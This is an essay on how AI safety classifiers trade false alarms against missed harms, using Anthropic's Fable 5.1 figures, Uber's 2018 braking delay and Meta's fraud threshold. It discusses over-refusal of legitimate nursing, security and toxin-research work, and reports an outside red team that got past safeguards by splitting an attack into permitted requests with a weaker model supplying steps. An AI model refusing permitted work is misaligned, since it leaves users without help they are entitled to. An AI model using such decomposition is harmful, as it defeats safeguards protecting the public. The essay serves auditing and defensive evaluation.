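A company can cut its flags by 85% by raising the threshold, building a better detector, or narrowing the definition of what the detector should catch. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones, and the company wants to flag only 0.75% of harmless requests. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold is enough, but the classifier then misses about 6% of harmful requests instead of 1%. A better classifier could reach 0.75% while still missing only 1% of harmful requests, and users would notice the same improvement in both cases.

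With the better classifier, the company could instead keep flagging 5% of harmless requests and miss only about 0.1% of harmful ones, a tenth as many as before. A company that uses all of an improvement to reduce false alarms leaves its product no less safe, but it gives up a large gain in safety for convenience.

Three published figures would usually identify the change:

| Change | False-alarm rate | Recall, by the old definition of harm | Recall, by the new definition |
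|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Falls | Falls | No new definition |
| Better detector, used to cut false alarms | Falls | Stays the same | No new definition |
| Narrower definition of harm | Falls | Falls | Can stay the same |

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks is compatible with every row. Anthropic's description suggests a mixture, because the company reported that the classifier got better at telling subtle cases apart and that its boundary moved to let more requests through.

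Part of the 60% cut in cybersecurity interventions comes from a change in what counts as a correct block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 was meant to refuse. Blocking the same request was therefore correct in August but would have been a false alarm in September. Anthropic's announcement describes the result as 60% fewer false positives in one place and 60% fewer interventions in another, which are different claims.

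For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish the kind of evidence that can distinguish these changes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers caught essentially every example in a test of harmful requests. They blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, and held up about as well as those did against an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts per task. A better detector should produce results like these, but a test on which the classifiers score close to 100% is too easy to reveal a small loss of recall on harder cases.

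Such tests also can't measure the full effect of a narrower definition. One outside team spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known attacks. It failed with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded by splitting the job into requests that the rules allow and having a weaker model supply the missing steps. No single request broke the rules, so a recall figure based on single requests would count no miss. (Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well by themselves.)

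The same system card shows why both kinds of error have to be reported together. It reports how often the model, with the classifiers off, helped with harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Anthropic tested the model through the API with no added instructions, and on the Claude.ai website, where a standing prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
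|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Wrong refusals fell in both settings. On Claude.ai, the newer model improved, refusing about 40% fewer harmless requests while helping with nearly the same share of harmful ones. Through the API, wrong refusals were already very rare, and the newer model helped with 74% more harmful requests. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the model had improved in both settings. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many that it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

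### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second.

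Uber had built in this one-second delay because the software often reported hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again, while Uber relied on the human driver to take over. But the car did not warn the driver during that second, in which it travelled about 19 metres, and the driver had been looking at a phone.

Commercial motives probably played a part too. *Business Insider* reported in November 2018 that Uber's product team had wanted to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride ahead of a planned demonstration for the chief executive. Loosening the detector spares passengers needless jolts, but the person who died was outside the car and had no say in the design.

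The NTSB gave the driver's inattention, not the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car could no longer avoid the collision, although it could have hit Herzberg at a lower speed.

Uber later removed the delay and improved the software. In a simulation of the same situation, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact. The old software had raised too many false alarms for Uber to trust it with the brakes, so Uber had suppressed the alarms before it had a detector that didn't need this.

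### Meta's 95% rule

Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers suspected of fraud only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that they were committing it. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices for ads to discourage them.

If the software's estimates are accurate, 19 of every 20 advertisers exactly at a 95% cut-off are fraudulent and one is honest. A company that sets the cut-off there is treating one wrongful ban as being as bad as 19 frauds that continue. Some caution is reasonable, because a ban can ruin an honest business. But the frauds mostly harm Meta's users rather than Meta, which also earns money from the fraudulent advertisements.

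According to Reuters, Meta had estimated internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. One document suggested that in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its efforts against fraud. Its spokesperson said the 10% estimate was rough and far too inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and denied that the 0.15% figure was a hard limit. Meta also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months, though these reports cover only the scams that users notice and report.

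The argument about complaints assumes that a company merely fails to notice its misses. At Meta, misses bring in revenue, which gives the company a stronger incentive to tolerate them. AI companies also earn money from harmful conversations, but it is probably a tiny share of their sales. Requiring near-certainty would hurt them in a different way, by switching off the example's novelty detector entirely, since only one in 39,600 of its flags is right.

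### The case for loosening

Some complaints are justified, and refusing to help can do harm. A nurse asking about a lab result may get a worse answer from a weaker model. A security team that has to rephrase every question will take longer to fix its systems, while attackers may already be using another tool. Anthropic's classifiers also scan files and search results, so users can lose access to the better model because of text they didn't write.

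Medical research is a particularly hard case. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks work on toxins would obstruct that kind of research, and the company would not see the patients who go without a new drug, just as it does not see the people harmed when the classifier misses a threat.

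Making a classifier stricter can also fail to reduce danger. If Perla's dangerous users move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's stricter classifier protects nobody from them. The total danger may even rise, though how many of them would switch is unknown.

Where people review the flags, loosening can improve their attention enough to make up for lost recall. If the example service removed 85% of its false alarms and its recall fell from 50% to 45%, it would raise about 29,700 flags a day, of which one in 6,600 would be right, and it would need about 212 reviewers instead of 1,415. If reviewers had recognised half of the dangerous conversations they read before the change, they would now have to recognise just under 56% to catch as many. That seems achievable with rarer false alarms and a smaller, better-trained team, but the operator would have to measure it. This benefit doesn't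 apply to automatic blocks and fallbacks such as Fable 5's, because no reviewer reads those requests first.

### Checks for an outsider

A customer, auditor or regulator can begin by asking who may change the threshold. If the person responsible for sales or for the cost of reviewers can raise it alone, the incentives described above will directly influence that decision. Someone without a revenue target should have to approve any change that could lower recall, including changes to the definition of harm and exemptions for particular customers. Temporary exemptions need an end date, as the disabled warning at Guam showed.

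The next thing to ask for is the log, in which each entry should give the date, the old and new thresholds, the reason, the person who approved the change, and both error rates before and after it. Public records usually contain much less. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records an 11 June revision to the text about the hidden restrictions, and the company's help page gives 6 August as the date of the new biology classifier. An outsider can learn from these entries when to look for an effect, but not how large it was.

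The log should also cover changes in what the company can see. In June, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. In September, it let eligible business customers use the model with no storage until a new system was ready. Under that system, the data will stay in the customer's own cloud, and the customer will by default do any human review. Customers have good reasons to want this privacy, but these changes could lower the chance of finding a slow, scattered attack without affecting the false-alarm rate or recall on single requests.

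Finally, the outsider should ask whether the company retests recall after every change, with the same dangerous examples and at the threshold it actually uses. The test set has to be large enough to distinguish a real drop in recall from chance. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 6%, misses in a set of 100 examples would go from about one to six, which could be chance. In a set of 500, they would go from about five to 30, too large a rise to attribute to chance. For a novelty detector, the examples should include held-out kinds of failure.

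Outsiders can do part of this. A customer can send the same few hundred harmless requests every month and count the fallbacks. If the count drops suddenly, it is worth asking the company for the matching recall figure. Testing with harmful requests needs the company's permission, which Anthropic has given to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tested both the old and the new safeguards in June, after someone found a way through them. It would be at least as useful to repeat such a test whenever a company announces that its users will see fewer interventions.
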